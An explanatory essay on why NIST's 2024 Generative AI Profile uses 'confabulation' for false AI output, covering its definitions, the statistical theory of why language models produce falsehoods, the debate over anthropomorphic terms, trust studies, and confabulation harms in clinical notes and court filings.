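# Why NIST's Generative AI Profile says "confabulation" instead of "hallucination"

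## What does NIST mean by "confabulation"?

In artificial intelligence, "confabulation" means false output that a system presents confidently, which most people call "hallucination." For example, a chatbot confabulates when it gives the wrong year for a treaty as confidently as it gives the right year for another. The word comes from neuropsychology, where it means producing false memories without intending to deceive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose it over "hallucination" for its July 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI.

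NIST is an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that design, build or use AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), or the Profile, applies that framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The Profile is also voluntary. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as copyright infringement and easier access to knowledge about chemical weapons, and suggests actions for managing them. Confabulation is the second risk listed. NIST included only risks for which it saw existing evidence and left out speculative risks from future systems.

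NIST began work on the Profile before it was ordered to. In June 2023 it launched a public working group of volunteers on generative AI and invited them to help develop such a profile. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, then directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Profile was not legally binding, and NIST's publication record still carries the July 2024 text (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024).

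### Three kinds of output under one name

NIST defines confabulation twice in the Profile. The short definition, in the list of risks, is "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and NIST adds that such content may mislead or deceive users. The longer definition, in Section 2.2, also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same context.

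Three hypothetical cases show how much these differ. Asked when a small town's library opened, a chatbot answers 1911 when the correct year is 1926, which is false content stated confidently. Asked to summarize a lease, it mentions a pet deposit that appears nowhere in the document. That output diverges from the input, even if the landlord does charge a pet deposit. Asked for a soup recipe, it writes one that serves four according to the first line and six according to the last, a contradiction that readers can see without knowing anything about soup.

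So the longer definition is broader than the short one. Under Section 2.2, a true statement in a summary still counts as a confabulation if the source did not contain it. The wording on divergence and contradiction also does not mention confidence. Anyone counting confabulations therefore has to check the library answer against outside facts, the summary against the lease, and the recipe only for internal contradictions.

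The definitions describe the system's output, without referring to anything it believes, remembers or intends. In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping confabulation with the technical risks, those that come from malfunction. It puts deliberate disinformation under "information integrity". If an LLM (large language model, a generative model that produces text) justifies a wrong answer with tidy logical steps, or with citations that do not support it, NIST counts those as confabulated too.

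In another footnote, NIST writes that false content is mostly a problem in text, whereas in images, audio or video "creative generation of non-factual content can be a desired behavior". Whether a false output is a fault therefore depends partly on what the user asked for. Someone who asks for a picture of a fox in a spacesuit wants an invented scene. The same applies to a request for a short story, although the footnote does not mention fiction.

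### Why NIST calls it a "natural result"

NIST classifies confabulation as a malfunction in a footnote, but in the main text it describes confabulation as "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". These descriptions are slightly at odds. NIST attributes confabulation to the way generative models approximate the statistical distribution of their training data, and gives next-token prediction as an example.

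An LLM takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After the words "The library opened in", a year is very likely. If the right year appeared often in the training text, it gets most of the probability. If it did not, the probability spreads over many plausible years, and the software still picks one. The sentence is equally fluent either way, and no step in this process checks whether it is true.

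NIST links this passage to a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). The paper begins with a made-up sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a system that writes such sentences from scratch will mostly write false ones, because most of the lunches it could describe never happened.

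Their result needs several conditions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so that no rule lets anyone work out a missing one from the others. Lunches and birthdays qualify; sums do not.
- Possible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
- The facts are "regular": given the training data, no unseen statement is a much better bet than any other.
- The model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she gives a 30 percent chance. A calibrated language model gives statements probabilities that match, on average, how often they occur in real text.

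In other respects, the setting makes it easier for the model to avoid falsehoods. The training text contains no errors, each document states at most one fact, and no user supplies a misleading prompt. Kalai and Vempala wanted to know whether the model would still produce falsehoods under these conditions.

The proof relies on an old statistical tool, the Good-Turing estimate. Count the facts that occur exactly once in the training set and divide by the number of documents. The answer estimates how often the next document from the same source would state a fact that the training set lacks. A calibrated model must put roughly that much probability on statements outside its training set. Nothing in the data separates the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability lands on falsehoods. In the simplest version, with at least 99 percent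 probability over training sets:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

where n is the number of training documents. Take 100 million documents, each reporting one lunch, and let 20 million of those lunches appear only once. The share seen once is 0.2. If falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one, the third term is 0.0003, and the last is 0.0007. A perfectly calibrated model will then produce false lunches at least 19.9 percent of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.15 the floor drops to 4.9 percent, so a model can escape the bound by being less well calibrated.

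The theorem covers fewer kinds of error than NIST's definition. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a summary must depart from its source, since a developer could check the summary against the source and filter out mismatches. Self-contradiction does not arise because the theorem's setting has only one fact per document. Invented citations mostly fall outside the theorem too, because it concerns facts seen once in training text, and books and articles tend to appear more than once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that those errors may have other causes, such as models too small for everything in their training data. The bound also depends heavily on the regularity condition. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same bounds, points out that without the condition's part about probabilities, the bound becomes empty once the training set is large enough relative to the number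 of unseen statements.

### Guessing and the question of inevitability

Two years later, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) filled in part of what was missing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which showed that any language model can also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate, less some correction terms. Whatever makes valid statements hard to tell from invalid ones therefore also leads the model to generate false ones.

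Sometimes the data have no pattern to learn, as with birthdays. At its 99 percent level, the 2023 formula gives no useful lower bound on birthday errors, because each person has only 364 wrong dates and the third term comes to 0.82. The matching term in the 2025 version is 2 ÷ 364, about half a percentage point, so the bound remains useful. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model, which has had only its initial training on a large body of text, to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

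In other cases the model is poor at the task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the paper, notes that models rarely make spelling mistakes.

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues also argue that, contrary to a common reading of NIST's example, producing text one token at a time does not in itself cause the errors, because any probability distribution over whole documents can also be written as a sequence of next-word probabilities. The errors come from fitting the model to the distribution of language. NIST's broader statement, that models approximate the distribution of their training data, is therefore better supported than its example.

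After initial training, developers refine a model further, often to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort by rewarding guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model asked for someone's birthday would therefore score 1/365 on average by guessing a date at random, but zero by answering "I don't know".

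Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. With a threshold of 90 percent confidence, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses nine. Guessing a random birthday now scores about minus nine on average, and answering has a better expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds 90 percent. Their argument about incentives is persuasive, but they did not train a model under the new scoring, so their paper doesn't show how many false answers the change would remove.

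Despite the "must" in the title of their 2023 paper, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. The 2025 paper says it is inevitable only for base models. A program that used a fixed table of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else, would never confabulate, but it would be badly calibrated and of little use as a model of language. Developers already make a milder version of this trade-off. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which both papers reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

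NIST's phrase "natural result" is compatible with all this if it is read as a claim about how base models come to be. NIST does not call confabulation inevitable in that passage, and it adds that the same statistical prediction can produce accurate and consistent text. Neither the passage nor the theorem implies that nothing can be done about confabulation.

### From the April draft to the July text

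The word "confabulation" was in the first public draft, so the people who commented on that draft cannot have given NIST the term. NIST released the draft on 29 April 2024, and the notice in the Federal Register (2024) invited comments until 2 June. *What life sciences companies need to know about NIST's new AI guidance* (DiAngelo, 2024) quoted the draft's definition of confabulation on 8 May. The earliest of the roughly eighty comments that NIST lists is dated 15 May.

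NIST changed the definition between April and July by adding the final clause about misleading or deceiving users. The draft's short version, which Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* reproduces, has the same core and the same note that people colloquially say "hallucinations" or "fabrications". It describes the output but not its effect on people.

The July version is longer than the draft, but it no longer gives confabulation a purpose. In the draft, as DiAngelo quotes it, systems present false content to meet "the programmed objective of fulfilling a user's prompt". That purpose fits poorly with an explanation based on statistical prediction. The July version replaces the phrase with "in response to prompts", which describes only when confabulation happens. NIST does not explain either change in the Profile.

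Comments on the draft covered much more than vocabulary. The software trade association SIIA (2024) began its recommendations by asking NIST to clarify which systems the Profile covered. In the draft, NIST had used "generative AI" mainly for "dual-use foundation models", a category from the executive order, but the July text refers more broadly to generative foundation models.

In a footnote to the July text, NIST says "some commenters" objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" anthropomorphize AI, or attribute human characteristics to it. NIST does not name them or say when they wrote. It also drew on the working group and several earlier requests for information for the Profile, so the objection may be older than the draft. If commenters first raised it in May or June, it supports a choice of word that NIST had already made.

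## Is "confabulation" less anthropomorphic than "hallucination"?

"Confabulation" is only slightly less anthropomorphic than "hallucination". It implies that a chatbot remembers things, whereas "hallucination" implies that it perceives them. Memory is the closer comparison for an LLM, which is a good reason to prefer "confabulation", but both words compare the system to a human mind. NIST doesn't claim in the Profile that its term avoids this problem.

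### The argument behind footnote 6

In footnote 6, NIST notes that commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication". NIST also calls anthropomorphizing a risk there, because it can "inappropriately attribute human characteristics to non-human entities". That is roughly the definition of "anthropomorphizing", and it doesn't identify a harm. NIST also doesn't explain in the footnote why "confabulation" is better.

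The implied argument seems to be that the word "hallucination" leads people to trust a chatbot too much. A person who hallucinates usually sees the world correctly, so a lawyer who hears that a chatbot "hallucinated" a court case assumes that it normally has a grasp of the facts and briefly lost it. The lawyer then trusts its next citation more than its record warrants.

NIST comes closest to this argument in its description of a separate risk, "Human-AI Configuration", which includes people inappropriately anthropomorphizing a system, relying on it too much, avoiding it without good reason and becoming emotionally entangled with it. NIST does not say that any of these causes another, and its longer section on the risk does not mention anthropomorphizing. The risk also concerns people interacting with a system, whereas footnote 6 is about the words other people use to describe one. NIST cites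 no evidence that those words affect anyone's trust.

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that human-like descriptions of AI promote misplaced trust and over-reliance, and obscure the responsibility of the people who build and use the systems. A commentary from the think tank Brookings, *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), applies the point about responsibility to legislation. If a policy states that "AI makes a decision", it is unclear which company or official must answer for the result.

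Calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations" could either raise or lower people's trust in it. Even if the word makes the chatbot seem human, it makes it seem like an unreliable human, since people do not usually rely on what someone says while hallucinating.

Writing for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, Garcia (2024) raised a similar concern about a different word in the April draft. *Comments of Public Knowledge* asked NIST to change "plagiarized" to "copyright infringing" in a suggested action about scanning a system's output, to "reduce intentionality and anthropomorphization of model outputs". Plagiarism is something a person does, while a text can infringe copyright whatever its producer intended. Garcia used "confabulation" twice in the same comments without objecting to it. In July NIST still used "plagiarism" in its definition of the intellectual property risk, so it did not apply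 the standard of footnote 6 consistently.

### Perception or memory

In medicine, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Clinical confabulation involves false memories, and it can occur in dementia or after a brain injury or stroke. For example, a patient who has been in hospital all week might tell a doctor that they went to the market yesterday. The story fills a gap in memory, and the patient does not notice that it is wrong.

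In *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (PLOS Digital Health, 2023), Smith, Greaves and Panch use this distinction to argue for "confabulation". They write that an LLM has no sensory experiences, so it cannot mistake them for reality. It generates plausible details from patterns in its training data, which looks more like the patient's story. In a table of pros and cons, they say that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness, but concede that it is less familiar and less evocative.

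Benning (2023) takes the comparison further in *"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating" in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*. A request for specific information can provoke a clinical confabulation, much as a prompt for references can lead a chatbot to output false ones. Benning also distinguishes confabulation from amnesia, in which the memory gap stays unfilled, and points out that a chatbot's false statements do not come from misperceiving the prompt.

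Doctors argued over the same question in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2023. Teva Brender, an internist, had used "hallucination" in an article on AI in medical practice. Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist, replied that "confabulation" was more consistent with clinical usage and that "hallucination" adds to the stigma on people who experience hallucinations. Brender agreed that the word should go but had doubts about the replacement. The clinical definition of confabulation rules out an intention to deceive, which is something only a being with goals could have. Calling false output a confabulation therefore arguably treats the software as alive too.

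Brender's point about intention is not decisive, since a thermometer also lacks any intent to deceive. False memory is the harder part of the definition to apply to software. According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, human and LLM confabulation are alike mainly in observable behaviour, such as filling gaps and keeping a story coherent. The mechanisms differ, and an LLM has no episodic memory, or memory of lived events, whereas the patient in hospital had real experiences to misremember.

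The argument about stigma is separate, because a word can stigmatize patients without making software seem human. It also applies to some extent to "confabulation", which is a symptom of dementia and brain injury.

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) call both words "anthropomorphizing analogies borrowed from psychiatry" but prefer "confabulation". This is partly because healthy people also confabulate, for example when they inadvertently add invented details to a story. Their reasoning is almost the opposite of that in footnote 6, because they recommend the word on the basis of a likeness between people and machines. They define confabulation as a "narrative impulse" that mirrors human storytelling. To test the idea, they used a classifier to score how story-like dialogue responses were, from 0 to 1.

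Responses labelled as hallucinations scored higher for storytelling, on average, in all three datasets. In FaithDial, the averages were 0.620 for hallucinated responses and 0.518 for truthful ones, but people had written those responses. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT generated the hallucinated responses, the gap was much smaller, 0.655 against 0.638. The evidence that LLMs in particular tend to tell stories is therefore weak.

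Smith and colleagues also value "confabulation" partly for its human associations. They compare LLMs to the brain's left hemisphere working without the right, and suggest that human oversight can stand in for the right hemisphere. They say they do not mean to anthropomorphize, but a term chosen partly because it evokes the brain is unlikely to stop readers from comparing LLMs to brains.

An essay in the magazine Undark (2023) found "confabulation" more apt than "hallucination" but objected that both words, as doctors use them, refer to the results of a malfunction. NIST's own phrase "natural result" partly supports that objection. The essay itself still anthropomorphizes the model, describing it as "attempting to paper over the gaps" in its training data, as though it had a purpose.

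### "Confidently" and "falsely assert"

If NIST avoids "hallucination" because it attributes human traits to software, the same standard should apply to the rest of its section on confabulation. One way to check is to use the four groups of human-like wording in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024): words that treat a system as a thinker ("know", "believe"), as an agent ("choose", "monitor"), as an organism ("neurons") or as a speaker ("ask", "tell").

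NIST's section describes generative AI systems that "confidently present" false content and an LLM that could "falsely assert that it is human". This wording treats the system as a thinker and a speaker, since confidence is ordinarily a state of mind and to assert something is to vouch for it. Bender and Inie object even to saying that AI makes "mistakes", so they would presumably object to both phrases.

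NIST could have written "without qualification" instead of "confidently." Both can describe the tone of a sentence with no hedge, such as "The library opened in 1911" rather than "The library may have opened around 1911," but "confidently" also suggests a mind. The choice matters because NIST gives "the confident nature of the response" as a common reason why users believe false content. Similarly, instead of writing that an LLM asserts it is human, NIST could have written that a system's output may include the false statement that the system is human. NIST is warning that users may take software for a person, but "asserts" implies that the software is a speaker.

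*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses the word "glosslighting" for using a term that evokes a familiar human meaning while keeping a narrow technical definition to fall back on, which people can do unintentionally. This criticism can be made of NIST's "confabulation", because NIST's definition covers only outputs, while the clinical meaning involves a person with a faulty memory. It probably applies less to "confabulation" than to "hallucination", if only because fewer readers know the clinical meaning of "confabulation".

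### Fabrication, bullshit and plain error

"Fabrication", the other word in footnote 6, is a worse choice than either medical term because it suggests an intent to deceive, as when someone fabricates evidence.

Several philosophers prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech by someone indifferent to the truth. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) adopts this usage. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that the term discourages people from seeing human features in a program and keeps the blame on programmers and users. According to PsyPost, they think "hallucination" wrongly suggests an error of perception.

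"Bullshit" still compares an LLM to a person, in this case a speaker who is indifferent to the truth. The term is also too broad for NIST's purpose. An LLM generates true and false sentences by the same process, so if that process is indifferent to truth, the correct year for a treaty is as much bullshit as an incorrect one. That may be a fair account of how LLMs work, but a guide to risks needs a name for only the outputs that are wrong.

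"Error" is the plainest option. Engineers talk about a thermometer's error without implying that it thinks, and NIST's definition already contains the phrase "erroneous or false content". But "error" also covers crashes, and it may not cover a true statement in a summary that isn't in the source, which Section 2.2 counts as a confabulation. "False or unsupported output" would fit better, but it is too clumsy for most people to use in conversation.

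Brookings also criticizes the label "hallucinations" for grouping together problems as different as missing source material, unclear prompts and manipulated training data. NIST's "confabulation" is just as broad. Researchers have defined the word more narrowly, but their definitions conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) reserves it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For instance, when asked repeatedly about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes outputs the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead uses "confabulation" for answers that are consistently wrong, and "semantic illusion" for errors that depend on the wording of the prompt.

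### Do human-like descriptions change trust?

No published experiment appears to compare "hallucination" with "confabulation". The nearest evidence comes from experiments on human-like descriptions of AI in general, and most found small effects or none.

Inie and colleagues surveyed 954 people about eight pairs of fictional products, such as two apps for diagnosing health problems. Participants read a short description of each product, one in human-like wording and the other in plain wording, and chose the product they would be more likely to trust. Over two studies, they chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times (51 percent) and the one with the plain description 2,441 times (49 percent). If wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in seven.

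Wording that treated the product as a thinker did slightly better. This kind of wording matters most here because "hallucinate" and "confabulate" both seem to be examples of it. But people favoured it 56.5 percent of the time in the first study and 49.8 percent in the second, after Inie and colleagues moved it to different products, so the products themselves may explain the first result. The survey also forced participants to choose, and some wrote that they had picked the lesser of two evils.

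In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts, asking 815 American participants about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages on it. One version of the text on LLMs said that nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Across texts about LLMs and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on twelve of thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the other.

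Another 97 people, included in the total, read articles about AI catastrophes and came away with a clearly more negative view of AI's effect on society, so the method could detect a change of opinion. Some questions also addressed the worry about accountability. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. Human-like wording made little or no difference to these rankings in the combined results. But Hou and colleagues did not measure trust, and they caution that repeated exposure over months could have effects that a single session does not.

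Earlier experiments on human-like features such as voice and appearance also gave mixed results, according to the review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, partly because trust has several components. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, an experiment with 270 Reddit users, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that people who saw an assistant as more human-like also tended to see it as more benevolent. Once they accounted for how intelligent the assistant seemed, they found no reliable link between seeming human-like and perceived ability or integrity. Ability presumably matters most when someone decides whether to believe a chatbot's answer. Mao and colleagues measured these judgements at the same time, so they cannot tell which caused which.

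*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest effects. The researchers showed 470 people either no video or one of three short videos, which presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how far LLMs possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, on a seven-point scale. The companion group averaged 2.76 and the others 2.40, which supports the claim that descriptions can lead people to see a mind in the system. But the companion group trusted LLM outputs less than the tool group did (4.31 against 4.77 out of seven), the opposite of what one would expect from the argument behind footnote 6.

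In a second study, 604 people answered factual questions with the help of answers from a fictitious LLM. They agreed with it about three quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. The video made a difference only for self-contradictory answers, which the Profile also counts as confabulations. One such answer described scuba diving at a sunken city as possible and then as completely banned. People who had watched the machine video agreed with 57 percent of these answers, compared with 62 percent across all groups. That video spent several minutes on how LLMs generate text, so the result is better evidence for explaining the technology than for changing one word.

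## What harm can confabulation do in high-stakes use?

Confabulation can lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment or a lawyer to cite a court case that does not exist. NIST describes the risk as a chain of events in which a system generates false content, a user believes it, often because the response sounds confident, and the user then acts on it or passes it on.

Harm can be prevented at any step between a false output and a decision based on it. If a doctor checks a false summary against the patient's records and corrects it, the doctor loses a few minutes. NIST considers the risk especially important to monitor in applications that involve "consequential decision making", where a false belief can do the most damage.

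### Why people believe false output

An LLM can confabulate the reasons it gives for an answer as well as the answer itself, and NIST warns that this may further mislead people into trusting the system. Careful readers can often test an answer by looking at the reasons for it, but made-up reasons can make a wrong answer look sound. Suppose a chatbot wrongly states that a drug is safe during pregnancy and cites a clinical trial that doesn't exist. The citation looks like the result of a search, but the model may have generated it in the same way as the answer, and readers would have to look for the trial to find out that it isn't real.

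False claims to be human may have a similar effect, though NIST does not say what harm would follow. A patient who thinks a nurse is answering presumably has less reason to check the answer.

Automation bias, or excessive deference to an automated system's output, makes confabulation more dangerous. NIST attributes this bias to the complexity and increasing reliability of generative AI. Someone who has checked fifty answers and found them all correct will probably check the next one less carefully, so a more accurate model can make its users more likely to miss the remaining errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes the same problem in current tools, where errors in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries are harder to catch than obvious ones. NIST also warns that experts may avoid generative AI unnecessarily and lose its benefits,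 so telling people to trust AI less is not a complete answer.

Confabulation can also harm people who never used the system. Elsewhere in the Profile, NIST notes that confabulations can spread as misinformation, and that a false inference about someone can be used against them. For example, an employer might turn down an applicant because a system wrongly inferred that the applicant had an illness.

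NIST does not quantify these harms. It says the scale and impact of confabulations are "difficult to estimate" because the possible effects vary so widely, and it describes the extent to which LLMs can deceive people as an emerging area of study. The medical and legal evidence published since then still shows much more clearly how often models produce false output than how often people act on it.

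### False sentences in medical notes

In NIST's hypothetical medical example, a confabulated summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Many doctors now use LLMs in a similar way. An "AI scribe" listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor edits and signs.

Asgari and colleagues describe their study as the largest manual evaluation of such notes. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences that LLMs had written under 18 experimental set-ups. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 1.47 percent of the sentences were hallucinations, with no basis in the original data. Of those, 44 percent were significant, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. That comes to about 191 unsupported sentences, about 84 of them significant.

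The LLMs also left out relevant information, at a rate of 3.45 percent. Omitting a patient's allergy can be as dangerous as inventing one. But NIST's definition mainly covers content that a system generates, so a count of confabulations would probably not include omissions.

Some errors are subtle. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated patient records, one AI-written summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control was worsening. NIST warns about this kind of confabulated reasoning. A doctor who relied on the summary might raise the dose again.

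*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also lists a summary that reversed a finding. It gave a positive result for a HINTS exam, a bedside test that helps distinguish a stroke from an inner-ear problem, when the result was negative. In 11 other instances, the model invented follow-up appointments or similar details. Another 15 errors came from the study's design, because the researchers had blacked out parts of the original notes and the model filled the gaps with words such as "headache".

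How many such errors reach a patient's record depends on how many the physician catches:

serious errors left = notes × sentences per note × share unsupported × share of those that are serious × (1 − share caught)

If 1,000 notes had 20 sentences each, they would contain 294 unsupported sentences at the rates Asgari and colleagues measured, and 129 of those would be serious errors. If physicians caught 90 percent of the serious errors, about 13 would remain. If automation bias lowered the catch rate to 60 percent, about 52 would remain. Both catch rates are assumed.

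If a better model halved the error rate, but physicians came to trust it and caught only 60 percent of errors instead of 90 percent, about 26 serious errors would remain, twice as many as with the worse model. A medical group can produce 1,000 notes in about eight days. That was the rate in the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in two months.

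The calculation covers only errors that reach the record, and these harm a patient only if someone later relies on them. It also assumes that physicians catch serious and trivial errors equally often. The catch rate is the least certain number. Physicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submitting it, but they were auditing their own notes and could not count the errors they overlooked.

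Doctors also make mistakes when they write notes themselves. In a footnote on bias, NIST points out that "harm" presumes some baseline for comparison, and for AI-written notes that baseline is the notes doctors would otherwise write. In the study of simulated records, clinicians gave the AI-written summary a higher average rating than the clinician-written one in 25 of 70 cases, and one of the clinician-written summaries left out something significant. An AI scribe that makes some errors could still make patients safer if it prevents more errors than it adds.

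### Invented and miscited cases in court

The legal evidence covers more of the chain, because judges record what happened after someone relied on false output.

NIST calls legal confabulations "pervasive" in then-current LLMs and cites a study that is now mainly of historical interest. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four LLMs with more than 800,000 queries about US federal court cases, sampling 5,000 cases from each of three levels of court. The queries included who wrote the majority opinion and whether the court affirmed the decision below. On questions with a known answer, GPT-4 gave false answers least often (58 percent of the time), followed by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 (88 percent).

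No database had answers to some questions, such as what a case's central holding was, so Dahl and colleagues asked each model these questions twice and counted contradictions. Two contradictory answers cannot both be right. The models gave contradictory answers about central holdings at least 63 percent of the time. The true error rate could be higher, because a model can also give the same wrong answer twice.

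Dahl and colleagues derived a confidence score for each answer, compared the scores with how often the answers were correct, and found that all four models were overconfident. The average gap was 19 percentage points for GPT-4, 10 for GPT-3.5 and 6 for PaLM 2, even though GPT-4 made the fewest errors. A more accurate model's confidence scores can therefore be less reliable for deciding which of its answers to doubt, though these scores don't measure how confident the wording sounds.

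Later models invent fewer citations, although the improvement has not been steady. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 prompts for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. About 25 percent of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or matched to the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These rates are not comparable with those of Dahl and colleagues, who chose the cases at random, because here the models chose which cases to cite. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

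Meanwhile, far more invented citations have come to light in court. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated false content. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it held 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026, as Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?*. Models invent a smaller share of citations than they did in 2023, so the growth probably reflects wider use of AI and more checking by judges and opponents. The true number of affected filings must be higher, because the database lists only cases in which a court noticed the problem.

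In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Catching this kind of error requires reading the case, not just confirming that it exists.

Lawyers who cite invented cases can face severe penalties. On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney who had cited four such cases in a lawsuit against the city, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). When a federal court asked for copies, she submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four. At a hearing, she offered three other cases before acknowledging that she could not find the original four, and she confirmed that she had used AI. The federal court fined her $7,500 and found that she had also misrepresented seven other cases. The suspension was also for other misconduct, including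 neglect of clients.

Such errors also harm clients and opponents. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case because of an attorney's false AI citations, then ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them.

Specialized legal tools search a database of real cases before they generate an answer, which reduces confabulation but does not eliminate it. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. Both companies have since released newer products. In October 2025, the research firm Vals AI tested three other legal tools and ChatGPT on 200 legal research questions, and LawNext (2025) reports that the AI systems were at least as accurate as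 lawyers. But the market leaders did not take part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the result provides little evidence about the tools that most lawyers use.

In a newer study, Demir tested the models themselves on 5,314 questions. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion and asked what an earlier case had held. In 1,670 of them, Demir removed the correct holding from the options, making "none of these" the right answer. Six LLMs, mostly small and cheap ones with little or no time to reason, still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. A lawyer who relied on such an answer would cite a real case for something it did not decide.

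### What NIST suggests doing

The Profile contains 212 suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. Eighteen are tagged "Confabulation". NIST sorts the actions by the four functions of the AI RMF: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (context and risks), Measure (testing) and Manage (responding to problems). Ten of the eighteen fall under Measure, five under Manage, three under Govern and none under Map.

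In action GV-1.3-002, NIST suggests that an organisation set minimum performance thresholds and review them before deciding whether to deploy a system. For example, a hospital could decide not to use an AI scribe if more than one sentence in 500 is unsupported. NIST does not specify the threshold or which kind of error to count.

The choice of which errors to count can decide which system passes. In Demir's test, the most cautious system was Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. When the correct holding was missing, Jev picked a wrong one 30 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the LLMs. But Jev also answered "none of these" to 26 percent of the questions that did have a correct option, while Gemini did so for fewer than 8 percent. Jev would pass a 35 percent limit on wrong picks and Gemini would fail, but a 10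 percent limit on needless abstentions would reverse the result. Across the whole test, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks of this kind than Gemini and at least 660 more needless abstentions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary search.

Action MS-2.5-003, the one most relevant to the court cases, suggests that organisations "review and verify sources and citations" before deployment and while the system is in use. NIST does not say how many outputs to check, who should check them, or whether verifying a citation means reading the source or only confirming that it exists.

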